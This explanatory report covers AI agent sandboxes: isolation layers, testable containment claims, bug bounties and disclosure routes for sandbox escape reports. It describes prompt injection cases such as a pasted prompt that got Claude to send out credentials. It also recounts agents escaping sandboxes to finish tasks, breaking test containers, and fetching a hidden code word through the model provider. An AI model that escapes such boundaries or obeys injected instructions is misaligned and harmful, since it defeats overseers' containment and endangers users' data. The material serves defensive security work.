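# Outside failure reports on AI agent sandboxes: receiving, reproducing and acting on them

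## What an agent sandbox is and what a failure report can show

An agent sandbox limits what an AI agent's code can read, write, run or contact. The agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a file editor or a browser. People put agents in sandboxes because the agents are allowed to run commands that nobody has read beforehand. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), the usual limits are a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. Companies that make agents publish statements of what their sandboxes prevent. Sometimes a researcher, a customer or a stranger whose server an agent broke into shows that one of those statements is false.

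### A coding agent in a project folder

When a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test, the model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a file. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the output, which the model reads before it produces the next request. The trace is the ordered record of prompts, tool calls, outputs and system events. The host is the developer's laptop, with its other programs. The sandbox separates the agent's commands from the host, and its boundary is the line that code inside the sandbox is not supposed to be able to cross.

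According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can by default write to the project folder, a temporary directory and any folder the developer has added. It can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. It can reach the network only through a relay that checks each destination. OpenAI's agent, Codex, also confines writes to the workspace but keeps the network off until the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

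OpenAI separates two things that failure reports often mix up. The sandbox mode fixes what a command can do technically, while the approval policy fixes when the agent must stop and ask. If a command ran outside the sandbox because the user clicked "yes", it hasn't crossed the boundary. (Clicking "yes" is a weak safeguard, admittedly. Users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and paid less attention the more of them they saw.)

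A sandbox can also cover only part of what an agent does. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but the built-in file tools, hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers (helper programs that supply extra tools) run outside it. The sandbox is off by default, and if it can't start, Claude Code by default runs the commands anyway. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, sandboxing is "only effective if all relevant effects are mediated". For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a boundary around the whole agent process. In an informal survey of 68 coding-agent users, *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) found that fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox.

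### The layers, and what each shares with the host

Every program gets files, memory and network connections through requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Kinds of sandbox differ mainly in which kernel handles those requests.

Process limits are the lightest layer. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux make the host's kernel refuse certain requests from one process and all its children. The agent's commands still share a kernel and a disk with the developer's other programs, such as a mail client. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that a flaw in the shared kernel could let code escape the sandbox.

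A container goes further by giving the code inside its own view of the filesystem, process list and network, so most of the host isn't visible. But the code still uses the host's kernel, and whoever sets up the container chooses which host folders and control interfaces to pass in, which is easy to get wrong. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that ordinary containers are generally not a strong enough boundary on their own. gVisor, an add-on for containers, handles most kernel requests in its own program, so the code inside reaches much less of the real kernel. At worst, work that opens and closes many files can run 10 to 200 times slower with gVisor.

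Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each agent a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The University of Cambridge, in its guidance for developers, explains that code that breaks out of a container reaches the host's kernel, while code in a microVM has to break hardware-enforced virtualisation first. Attackers have escaped containers in practice through kernel flaws. The microVM and the host still share the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), the code that imitates hardware devices, and any folder that the user mounts inside the microVM, so even a flawless microVM does not protect a mounted project folder that the agent is free to overwrite.

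None of these layers controls where data may go, so makers add a network proxy, a relay outside the boundary that all traffic has to pass through. The proxy has an allowlist of permitted destinations and refuses all others. It often runs on the host, so hostile code in the sandbox can repeatedly send input to a program on the host. Claude Code's proxy checks the hostname that a command requests and, by default, doesn't inspect encrypted traffic.

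Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that file limits and network limits also depend on each other. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send away the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and without the file limit it could tamper with the system until it had network access. Claude Code's commands can read those keys by default, so preventing their theft depends almost entirely on the proxy, the newest part of the design. Across its own products, Anthropic found the hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel filters dependable, but the allowlist proxy its engineers had written themselves failed.

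### Why the code inside counts as hostile

Sandbox designers treat code from a developer's own coding agent as hostile. The agent usually isn't an attacker, but it can go wrong in largely unrelated ways.

The best known is prompt injection, in which the agent reads text, such as a README file in a downloaded project, and obeys it as an instruction. Training and filters make this less likely but don't rule it out. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with a hundred adaptive attempts. The instruction can also come through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but contained a request to send out login credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The request appeared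 to come from the user, so there was nothing anomalous for the model's defences to detect, and only limits on file and network access could have stopped the theft.

Agents also make plain mistakes. A model can invent the name of a software package and install whatever malware someone has published under that name. It can also do things nobody requested. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

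The most awkward case is an agent that pursues its assigned task by means nobody intended. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" leave a sandbox to finish a job. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent under a security test may find it easier to break the test environment than to solve the problem. Marchand and colleagues saw this happen when models found four ways out of their test containers that the designers hadn't planned.

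Prasakis concludes that designers should assume an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, regardless of why an agent might turn hostile. If a sandbox's maker claims that no code can get out, a reporter can therefore disprove the claim with a hand-written script that crosses the boundary, without showing that a real model would ever write such code.

### One trace against a universal claim

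A containment claim is the maker's statement of what the sandbox prevents, for which attacker, version and settings. Such claims are universal in form. For example, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox, it wrote that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". The current documentation says the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary".

A containment claim means that no program an attacker of kind *A* can run inside version *v* under settings *s* can reach *X*. A single program that reaches *X* makes the claim false, however many others failed and however contrived the successful one looks. Reproduction matters because the reporter may have misread a log or had the sandbox switched off without knowing it. Once someone has reproduced the result under the stated conditions, the claim is refuted.

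Failed attacks cannot prove that a sandbox is secure. Things can "be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse", wrote Herley (2016) in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Failed attacks do provide some evidence, though. If *n* independent attempts of the same kind all fail, one can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below roughly 3/*n*, so 300 failures put it below about 1%. But an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt is likely to succeed within a few hundred attempts. The bound also applies only to attempts of that kind, so a different attacker, a bigger budget or a changed setting requires a new count.

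Marchand and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, built 18 test sandboxes, each a container inside a virtual machine, and planted a known flaw in every one. They gave each model a command line inside the container and asked it to read a secret file outside it. Each model had five attempts per sandbox, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. No model succeeded on the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. Within about two months of publication, they tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. One of these, Claude Mythos Preview, got out at least once in five attempts on the harder tasks too.

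Both the model and the budget had changed, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference. That hardly matters for a containment claim, because the flaws had been there from the start; Marchand and colleagues had planted them. A maker who didn't know about the flaws and saw only the first round of results might have taken the zeros as evidence of a sound sandbox. Five failures in a row can't even rule out a success rate of 45%. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest treating a test environment as effectively secure if agents told to cheat can't break it for, say, $10,000, and add that this is "not a guarantee". It seems right to report a failed attack this way, by stating how much was spent on it.

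Refutation has limits too, because a counterexample disproves only the claims it contradicts. A third party showed Anthropic that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, could follow instructions hidden in a file and upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The allowlist had to include that service for the product to work, so the attack didn't contradict any claim about which hosts the agent could contact. It disproved the assumption that a permitted destination is safe, and Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as granting access to every function reachable at that address.

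### Who sends the reports

The same reasoning applies whoever finds the failure, but outside reporters differ in the evidence they provide and in how much we could infer if they reported nothing.

In commissioned red-teaming, the maker hires outside specialists to attack the sandbox within an agreed scope. The maker knows how many hours they worked, what access they had and which settings they tried, so it can state how far the test supports the claim even if they find nothing. The weakness is that the maker chose the scope. An exercise by the maker's own staff, like the pasted prompt above, can be just as instructive, but it isn't outside evidence.

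An open bug bounty pays anyone who finds a flaw that qualifies under published rules. Nobody knows how much effort people put into looking, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. The rules can be good, as they were at Pwn2Own, a similar hacking contest that added a category for coding agents at its Berlin event in 2026. Rashidi recounts that entries had to exploit a flaw through a common use of the agent. The organisers excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) that crossed no security boundary, along with anything that needed an unsafe or permission-less mode. Contestants still demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and a single bug in Codex earned $40,000. Several entries against Claude Code and Codex duplicated flaws that the vendor already knew about, which is a reason to act quickly on a report, since other people can find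 the same flaw.

Unsolicited reports come from people who chose the target themselves, with no contract and often no promise of payment. The reports vary widely in quality, but together they can reveal a pattern. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports through its disclosure programme showing that Claude Code processed material from a project folder before the user had said whether to trust it. The fix in each case was to delay that processing until the user had answered.

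A notice can also come from an injured party, who wasn't looking for a flaw and may never have heard of the sandbox. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was in that position in 2026 after an OpenAI agent system escaped its sandbox and broke in. An injured party typically has logs of what the agent did on the party's own machines but can't supply the version, settings or prompts. It also has to stop the damage, which can't wait until someone has cleanly reproduced the failure.

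### From claim to restated claim

Every report goes through the same steps, whatever its origin. The maker has made a claim precise enough to be false, and the report contains a trace that seems to contradict it. Someone then reproduces the failure on the same version and settings, with a canary (a harmless marked file, credential or server) in place of anything real. Once the failed assumption is identified, the maker changes the design, ideally so that every trace that depends on that failure stops working, not just the reported one. Retesting covers the original trace, variants of it, and ordinary work that the change might have broken. Finally, the maker restates the claim, more narrowly if the report exposed a limit that the fix doesn't remove. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes essentially this loop, drawing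 on Karl Popper's account of how scientific theories change and Imre Lakatos's account of how theorems do. In Böhme's account, the maker patches both the system and the method that was supposed to protect it, then looks for the next counterexample.

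## Stating a containment claim that a report can test

No outside reporter can contradict the claim "our agents run in a secure sandbox". If someone reads a file outside the container, the maker can answer that the container was never the boundary. If someone sends data to an unknown server, the maker can say the customer had left the network open. Both answers may be true, but the maker can choose them after seeing the report.

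A testable claim specifies six things in advance: the asset the sandbox protects, what the attacker already controls, the boundary, the version and settings, the exclusions, and the observation that would count as a breach. Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes for running agents' code, came close to publishing all six in the rules of a public contest. Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total, through the bug bounty company HackerOne, to people who broke out of Vercel Sandbox between 18 August and 1 September.

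### From a slogan to a claim

Calling a sandbox "secure" leaves out what is protected and from whom. Vercel runs many customers' code on shared machines, so the obvious asset to protect is other customers' data. The rules also cover the host, the availability of other customers' sandboxes (crashing one counts as a breach), and credentials that Vercel's firewall adds to outgoing requests so that the code never holds them.

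Vercel's payments show how it ranked these assets. It offered $25,000 to $50,000 for a critical flaw, $10,000 to $25,000 for a high-severity one, $5,000 to $10,000 for a medium one and $1,000 to $5,000 for a low one. The $50,000 maximum was for a flaw that let an attacker read or modify another customer's data. At $50,000 each, the pool would have covered 20 reports, and the contest would have closed early if the money ran out.

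The next part of the claim describes the attacker. On Vercel's platform, a customer's code runs in a Linux container inside a microVM on the host. Vercel assumes that the code is "fully hostile", with root (full administrator rights) in the container and full access to the microVM's kernel. Because the assumption grants the attacker so much, a reporter doesn't have to explain how an agent would have obtained root. A maker who assumes a weaker attacker has an easier claim to defend, but the claim stops applying as soon as an agent gains administrator rights, which agents often need to install software.

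Vercel then says that "the microVM, not the container, is the security boundary." The firewall is the network half of the boundary, and it runs on the host, where code inside the microVM can't modify it or switch it off. Tuttle (2026), writing for Vercel in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, names both because code with an open internet connection can send data away without attacking the microVM. Tuttle lists several assumptions that have failed in this way. A designer may believe that a sandbox is offline when it can still look up internet addresses, that an empty allowlist blocks everything when it blocks nothing, or that a trusted package server won't pass data on. The microVM works as designed in all of these cases, so "Each agent gets its own microVM" is a poor containment claim even though it describes the product accurately.

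The rules are weakest in specifying the version under test. Vercel Sandbox is a hosted service, and the announcement gives dates but no version number. Vercel also promised to ship fixes as it confirmed findings, so the sandbox may have changed between the first day and the last. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the Pwn2Own contests, has stricter rules. For one virtual-machine target, they name the guest operating system release (Windows 11 24H2 or Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.5) and list the virtual hardware components that don't count. The maker of a hosted service could achieve most of that precision by publishing a build identifier. If it doesn't, reporters should record the exact time of every attempt.

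The last part is the observation. Vercel asked reporters to start a sandbox and demonstrate the impact live, and it set each payment by the greatest impact the reporter could demonstrate. It paid once per root cause, so ten traces that exploited the same mistake would earn one bounty. The announcement doesn't spell out what a demonstration has to look like for each asset, but canaries make that easy to do:

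- For another customer's data, the reporter opens a second account, plants a marked file in its sandbox and reads the file from the first account.
- For the firewall, a marked server that the network policy doesn't permit receives a request from the sandbox.
- For the credentials, the value of a dummy credential turns up inside the microVM.

With all the parts in place, the slogan turns into something like this:

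> On Vercel Sandbox as it ran on 18 August 2026, code with root in its container and full control of its microVM's kernel cannot reach the host, or read, change or crash another customer's sandbox. If the customer has set a restrictive network policy, the code also cannot contact a destination the policy does not allow or obtain a credential that the firewall holds. One live demonstration, using canaries, that code can do any of these things refutes the claim, but an escape from the container into the microVM does not count as a breach.

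Vercel didn't publish the claim in this form. The canaries and the condition about the network policy are additions, and the condition matters a great deal.

Two of Vercel's other commitments, though not part of the claim, make it harder to abandon later. Vercel published a list of flaw types it would treat as known duplicates, so reporters could check it before spending a week on one. According to *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape* (Lagonsin, 2026), it also promised to publish what people had broken and what it had fixed, whatever the outcome. Without that promise, a maker could run a contest and publish only a flattering result.

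Even a favorable result would have had the usual weakness of an open bounty, because the $1 million capped payouts and didn't measure effort. In an earlier test, Vercel's chief technology officer used an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with no safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model didn't get out, though it mapped the microVM's kernel and wrote a tool for bombarding software with malformed input. The effort behind this test is also unknown, because Vercel's announcement gives neither a budget nor a number of attempts.

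### How settings change the network claim

Vercel Sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*. An agent that runs on the default settings and uploads a customer's files to a stranger has therefore not breached the sandbox. Deno sells a similar sandbox with the same default.

The default setting is somewhat at odds with Tuttle's title, since by that standard it gives customers half a sandbox. Tuttle answers that every customer can use the firewall, and that the aim is to make permissions explicit, not to keep every sandbox offline. That's a fair way to design a product, since many agents can't do their work without installing packages. But a customer who reads "isolated" and never opens the firewall documentation will think Vercel has promised something it hasn't.

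Customers who write an allowlist may also get less protection than they expect. Under an ordinary domain rule, Vercel's firewall, like Claude Code's proxy, checks the requested hostname but doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. Large hosting providers serve many websites from the same machines, so a request made under a permitted name can reach a different site. Vercel acknowledges that a domain allowlist "constrains which hostname a connection negotiates", not which application answers. Customers who need more can choose a stricter rule that makes the firewall decrypt the request and set the hostname itself. A customer who permits a range of IP addresses but lists no domains also leaves hostname lookups unrestricted, and those lookups can carry data out.

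Another provider, E2B, has an unexpected exception. E2B's *Internet access* says that when a customer permits any domain, E2B also permits all traffic to Google's public DNS server. The server doesn't appear in the customer's allowlist, and blocking its address has no effect, though a separate setting does remove the exception. A tester who saw this traffic could report it in good faith, and E2B could correctly reply that the sandbox was behaving as documented.

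Documenting a limit makes a containment claim clear only if the maker's other statements agree with it. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AIR, a security company, had found a way to get data out of Vercel Sandbox through an approved server, without the sandbox contacting the attacker's server. Vercel's contest rules counted "exfiltrating data" as a breach of the network boundary, but its documentation describes control over hostnames, which AIR's method left intact. Someone relying on the contest rules would call this a refutation, while someone relying on the documentation might not report it. A maker can avoid this conflict by stating its containment claim in one place and linking to it from every other page.

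### A benchmark that disclaims the network

A much smaller project shows that stating a limit plainly takes little effort. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether coding agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions. The assets to protect are the hidden programs that score the agent's work, the reference solutions, and the records of the earlier sessions. An agent that could read those files might pass without remembering anything.

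Each agent works in a container that holds its task folder and a read-only copy of the configuration it needs to call its model. Singh claims that the scoring material is absent from the container's filesystem, but adds that "we do not claim network isolation". The container has an ordinary network connection because it has to reach a model hosted by OpenAI, and only a sentence in the prompt discourages the agent from using the connection for anything else.

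Singh backs the filesystem claim with three passing tests. They confirmed that neither the host's user folders nor any of the scoring material is visible inside the container. They also confirmed that neither the agent nor a second model, which processes the logs between sessions, could read a planted canary, and that both still worked. That last check is needed because a broken container would pass every test of what it can't read. If the isolation isn't available, the benchmark records a failure instead of running the agent unprotected, as Claude Code does by default.

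These tests only check configuration, though. They would catch a folder mounted by mistake, but nobody tried to break out of the container. Singh words the claim accordingly, noting that the scoring material is still on the host and that a future debugging change could expose it again.

Singh is cautious because the first run had no such isolation. An audit found that agents could read outside their task folders and that the second model could run from the folder containing everything, so Singh stopped using those results as positive evidence. An automatic scanner also flagged some results from the later, isolated run. Singh traced these flags to text the agents were supposed to see, and reported no evidence that agents had read hidden files, but explicitly did not claim zero contamination.

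Excluding the network from the claim still has a drawback. Singh has since published the session records, so an agent in a new run could in principle download from the web a file that the container keeps off its disk. The filesystem claim would remain true, but the scores would be worthless. People who read benchmark scores want to know that the agent didn't see the answers by any route, and the claim covers only the filesystem.

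### What exclusions save and what they lose

Vercel excludes escapes that only go from the container into the microVM because its rules already assume the attacker has the access such an escape would give. GitHub draws the same line for Codespaces, its hosted programming environments. Users have root in their own container by design, so showing it earns no reward, but using that access to cross the virtual machine's boundary or reach another user is in scope.

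Google once made the opposite choice. According to Google's *Systems Sandboxing*, an older page about its reward programme, a researcher who got far enough into a service to hit its sandbox had already found something in scope, even if the sandbox stopped the attack. Google relied on several layers of defence and wanted to know when one of them failed.

Both policies make sense, but for different purposes. Google's brings in more information about layers that might matter later. Vercel's focuses two weeks of expert attention on the boundaries between customers, and states in advance that a container escape earns no reward. This disadvantages customers who rely on the container as a security boundary, for instance by keeping a secret outside it in the same microVM. Vercel describes the container's separation as a convenience for developers, but customers who haven't read that description may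 not know to avoid relying on it.

Exclusions by component are harder to defend. In a separate bounty programme for its software projects, Vercel excludes flaws in third-party dependencies unless the project misuses them. That seems fine for a code library, since the report belongs with whoever maintains the dependency. But a sandbox consists largely of other people's code. The contest turned up a Linux kernel flaw that let a researcher read the memory of Vercel's hosts, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). A maker with a strict third-party exclusion could have rejected that report, and its customers would have been just as exposed. A containment claim should define its exclusions by the outcomes the maker doesn't promise to prevent, regardless of who wrote the faulty code.

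The most debatable exclusion concerns static analysis, finding flaws by examining code without running an attack. Vercel refused to pay for findings that rested on static analysis alone, saying "we need to see the boundary break". The case for this has grown stronger as language models have made plausible reports easy to write. In July 2026 GitHub split its bounty programme into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). An engineer may need hours to work out whether an argument about kernel code is right, but can quickly check whether a canary file turned up. Vercel's rule also has a logical basis, because an argument from code gives a reason to think that some program could cross the boundary but isn't yet a counterexample to the containment claim.

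Still, some real flaws are hard to demonstrate on a live service without hurting people. The researcher read host memory on Vercel's production system, but he crashed and took over a host only on his own machines, set up to match Vercel's. A crash in production would have taken down every sandbox on that host, including those of customers outside the contest. A reporter who can't afford to build a replica may only be able to argue from the code. Other flaws need rare timing or unusual hardware, and an attacker more patient than a bounty hunter may eventually exploit them.

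A sandbox's maker can reasonably require a live demonstration before paying a bounty, but not before reading a report. If a reporter names the exact assumption in the code that fails, an engineer can spend an hour trying to demonstrate the failure, and the maker owes no bounty if the attempt doesn't succeed. A real flaw makes the containment claim false even if the person who found it doesn't qualify for a bounty.

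## Receiving a report and deciding what to do first

When a failure report arrives, nobody at the maker knows yet whether it is true. The person who opens it has to work out which containment claim it contradicts, whether the failure is hurting anyone now, and how long the maker has before the details become public. How well they can answer these questions depends on what the reporter wrote down and how the report reached the maker.

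### What a usable report contains

A report has to give enough detail for a stranger to set up the same conditions. It should state the versions of the sandbox and the agent, every non-default setting, the operating system, and the starting state, including which files, folders and credentials were present. The reporter should attach the full trace, including failed attempts, and put the expected result next to the observed one. Quoting the maker's documentation for the expected result helps, because otherwise the two sides may discover weeks later that they disagree about what the sandbox was supposed to prevent.

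The number of attempts matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because a model may act differently when given the same task twice. An engineer who knows that the failure appeared in one run out of fifty won't dismiss the report after three clean reruns. The reporter should also list everything the test touched. If the agent reached someone else's server, the maker has to handle an incident as well as fix a bug.

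The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, has a chapter on receiving reports and an annex on what to request in them, according to its table of contents (ISO, 2018). ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. A companion standard from 2019, ISO/IEC 30111, covers processing and fixing reported flaws, and ISO has a replacement in working draft. Both current editions are older than coding agents, so they may not mention traces or model versions.

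AI developers' own report forms often collect too little information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Developers said they need to know the model, its version and how the reporter reached it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Only two forms include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, which recipients considered critical for deciding what to handle first.

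A good report on an invented product might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | ExampleBox 2.4.1, build 8837 |
| Agent | ExampleAgent 1.9. The same failure occurs with a command typed by hand, so the model makes no difference |
| Host | Laptop running Ubuntu 24.04 |
| Settings | Defaults, except for one change to the list of writable folders (settings file attached) |
| Claim contradicted | "Commands can write only to the project folder and to folders on the writable list" |
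| Starting state | An empty project. A separate folder, `notes`, holds one canary file containing the word "unchanged" |
| Steps | Put `notes` on the writable list and start a session. Take `notes` off the list. Pause and resume the session. Ask the agent to edit the canary file |
| Expected result | The sandbox refuses the edit |
| Observed result | The edit succeeds, and the canary file now contains "changed" |
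| Attempts | The edit succeeded in 10 of 10 resumed sessions and in 0 of 10 new sessions |
| What the test touched | The canary file only, on the reporter's own laptop. No network traffic and no other person's data |
| Trace | Attached in full for all 20 attempts, with times in UTC |
| Publication | Nobody else knows. The reporter plans to publish after 45 days |

The ten new sessions in which the sandbox worked are probably the most useful part of the report, though many reporters would leave them out. They give the engineer a reason to look at what happens when a session resumes.

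An injured party can't fill in most of this form, so the maker has to supply the rest. *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends an old engineering rule: be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. A maker can therefore ask for every field but should still read a report that fills in only three.

### Four routes and their deadlines

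Most people who report a flaw go straight to the maker, through a bounty or disclosure programme. This gets the report to the people who can fix the flaw, but it also gives the maker control over the timing. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's terms support a researcher's right to publish, but the company asks researchers to coordinate the date with it. OpenAI has a bug bounty and a separate route for reporting security incidents. The separate route is better suited to someone harmed by a failure.

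If a sandbox is open source, the reporter can often open a private advisory on its code repository. Only the reporter and the maintainers can see the advisory, and they can draft the fix and the public notice there. There is no deadline unless the two sides agree on one, so a report to an inactive project can go unanswered indefinitely.

A broker takes a report of a flaw from a researcher, passes it to the maker and sets its own deadline. The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company TrendAI, gives makers 120 days, according to its *Disclosure Policy*. If a maker ignores two messages, the broker may publish the flaw 15 business days after the first. If the maker decides not to fix the flaw, the broker publishes it with a summary of their correspondence.

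Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex and records how OpenAI handled the report. The designers had assumed that the part of Codex that runs JavaScript was isolated, but code from a malicious project could escape it and run with the user's permissions. Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability broker, reported the flaw on 24 February, and OpenAI acknowledged the report the next day. OpenAI asked for clarification on 5 March, got it on 9 March, and said on 6 April that it could reproduce the behaviour. A week later it rejected the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty.

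The broker replied the same day that it didn't want a bounty and asked when a fix would come. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the "default Codex product surface". On 28 April, 63 days after the first report, the Zero Day Initiative published the flaw without a fix. The only protection it could suggest was to restrict use of the product.

OpenAI may have been right about the bounty, but its first answer didn't settle whether it would fix the flaw. A maker can fairly limit its containment claim to the default settings. Still, OpenAI's second answer would have been more useful if it had named the non-default feature, so that users could switch it off. The published record doesn't identify that feature.

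A second Codex flaw went through the same broker with a better result. A contestant demonstrated it at the Pwn2Own hacking contest, and the broker reported it on 2 June. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) was published with OpenAI's fix on 10 September, 100 days later. One plausible reason is that the contest rules had already specified which settings counted.

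The fourth route is a national coordinator. In the United States that is CERT/CC, which the federal cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It may move the date if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw. A coordinator is especially useful when the maker has stopped maintaining the product.

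Cohere, an AI company, had stopped maintaining Terrarium, its open-source sandbox for running Python code written by users or language models. Terrarium's designers had placed a dummy object inside the sandbox and assumed it was cut off from the surrounding program. But the object inherited features from that program, and code in the sandbox could use them to take control of the program, with administrator rights in its container. CERT/CC notified Cohere on 19 February and made the flaw public 61 days later, on 21 April, when it could offer only mitigations, such as separating the container from the rest of the network. Claw Times' *Cohere Terrarium Sandbox Escape (CVE-2026-5752, CVSS 9.3) Enables Root Code Execution* told readers to treat the flaw as "an active, unpatched risk".

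That changed within three days. CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), as revised on 24 April, lists version 1.0.1 as both the patch and the last release, since Cohere has archived the project. No fix had appeared during two months of private notice, but one appeared soon after publication. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that publication caused the release.

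Users still got contradictory information. The copy of the flaw's CVE record in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026), which includes data from 30 September, lists 1.0.1 as an affected version. Automatic scanners read the CVE record, so a customer who had installed the patch could still have got a warning five months later. The safest course is to move to another sandbox, because Cohere won't fix the next flaw.

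Some organisations that report flaws are now giving makers less time. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, had given makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 more to install the fix. It now publishes after 90 days whether or not a patch exists (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, says the time is being cut because language models have made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and because attackers can now work out an exploit from a patch almost immediately.

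Anthropic made a similar change in the same week, setting disclosure deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, the new deadlines apply to flaws that Anthropic reports to other companies from January 2027, not to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Under a 30-day deadline, the first Codex flaw would have become public on 26 March, 11 days before OpenAI said it could reproduce it.

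### One flaw, many makers

Some failures are not the responsibility of any single maker. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training and testing AI models, found one while preparing an experiment. Its researchers put an agent in a sandbox with web access turned off and asked for a code word that they had removed from the files. They expected every model to fail, but in one run GPT-5.6 Sol Pro submitted the right word.

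Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape*, published in August 2026, explains that the sandbox could reach only the server that passed the agent's requests to the model. But the model's provider could fetch web pages on request, so the agent asked it to fetch one. The designers had assumed that a sandbox was offline if it could contact nothing except the model. The Cowork attack exposed much the same assumption, that a permitted destination is safe.

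Many evaluation tools had the same gap, so one report wasn't enough. Prime Intellect fixed its own tool, *verifiers*, and Meridian Labs fixed two others, Inspect and Inspect SWE. Prime Intellect also looked at inference engines, the programs that run and serve models, because an attacker might use the same function to reach a company's internal services. It disclosed the flaws it found and describes them all as remediated, though the protection varies. TensorRT LLM and NVIDIA Dynamo now refuse to fetch remote content by default. SGLang added an allowlist, equivalent to one vLLM already had, but the operator has to turn it on, so upgrading SGLang alone makes the operator no safer.

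Before publishing, Prime Intellect warned several evaluation organisations, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, because they test unreleased models with weaker safeguards. It had to decide for itself whom to warn. It complains that knowledge of such tricks stays with whoever happens to be watching an agent, and calls for it to be shared more widely.

A large part of CERT/CC's work is handling reports of flaws that affect many companies, at least in ordinary software. But Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers know even less about such coordinators than software security experts do. It's also unclear whether a coordinator would want this kind of report, because, as Prime Intellect says, an agent can earn its score by unintended means without exploiting a classic security vulnerability.

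Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, which can send a single report to dozens of developers, coordinators and incident databases. The reporter fills in one form with six required fields. They haven't yet measured whether the system speeds up fixes. Every additional recipient could leak the flaw, and the first maker to release a patch may reveal it to people attacking the other makers. The recipients should therefore agree on a release date before any of them ships a fix.

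### Legal protection for testers

Testing a sandbox means trying to break into a computer system, which can be a crime in many countries. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced it would no longer bring charges under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy may not cover a researcher who gets an agent to misbehave without breaking any access control.

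HackerOne offers makers two standard promises, known as safe harbours. The older one covers ordinary security research, and the newer one, which HackerOne (2026) launched in January, covers AI testing, including attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The newer one is in line with the recommendations of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), the paper on outside flaw reports that preceded FLARE-AI. A sandbox maker should probably adopt both, since a single trace may start with a prompt injection and end with a kernel flaw.

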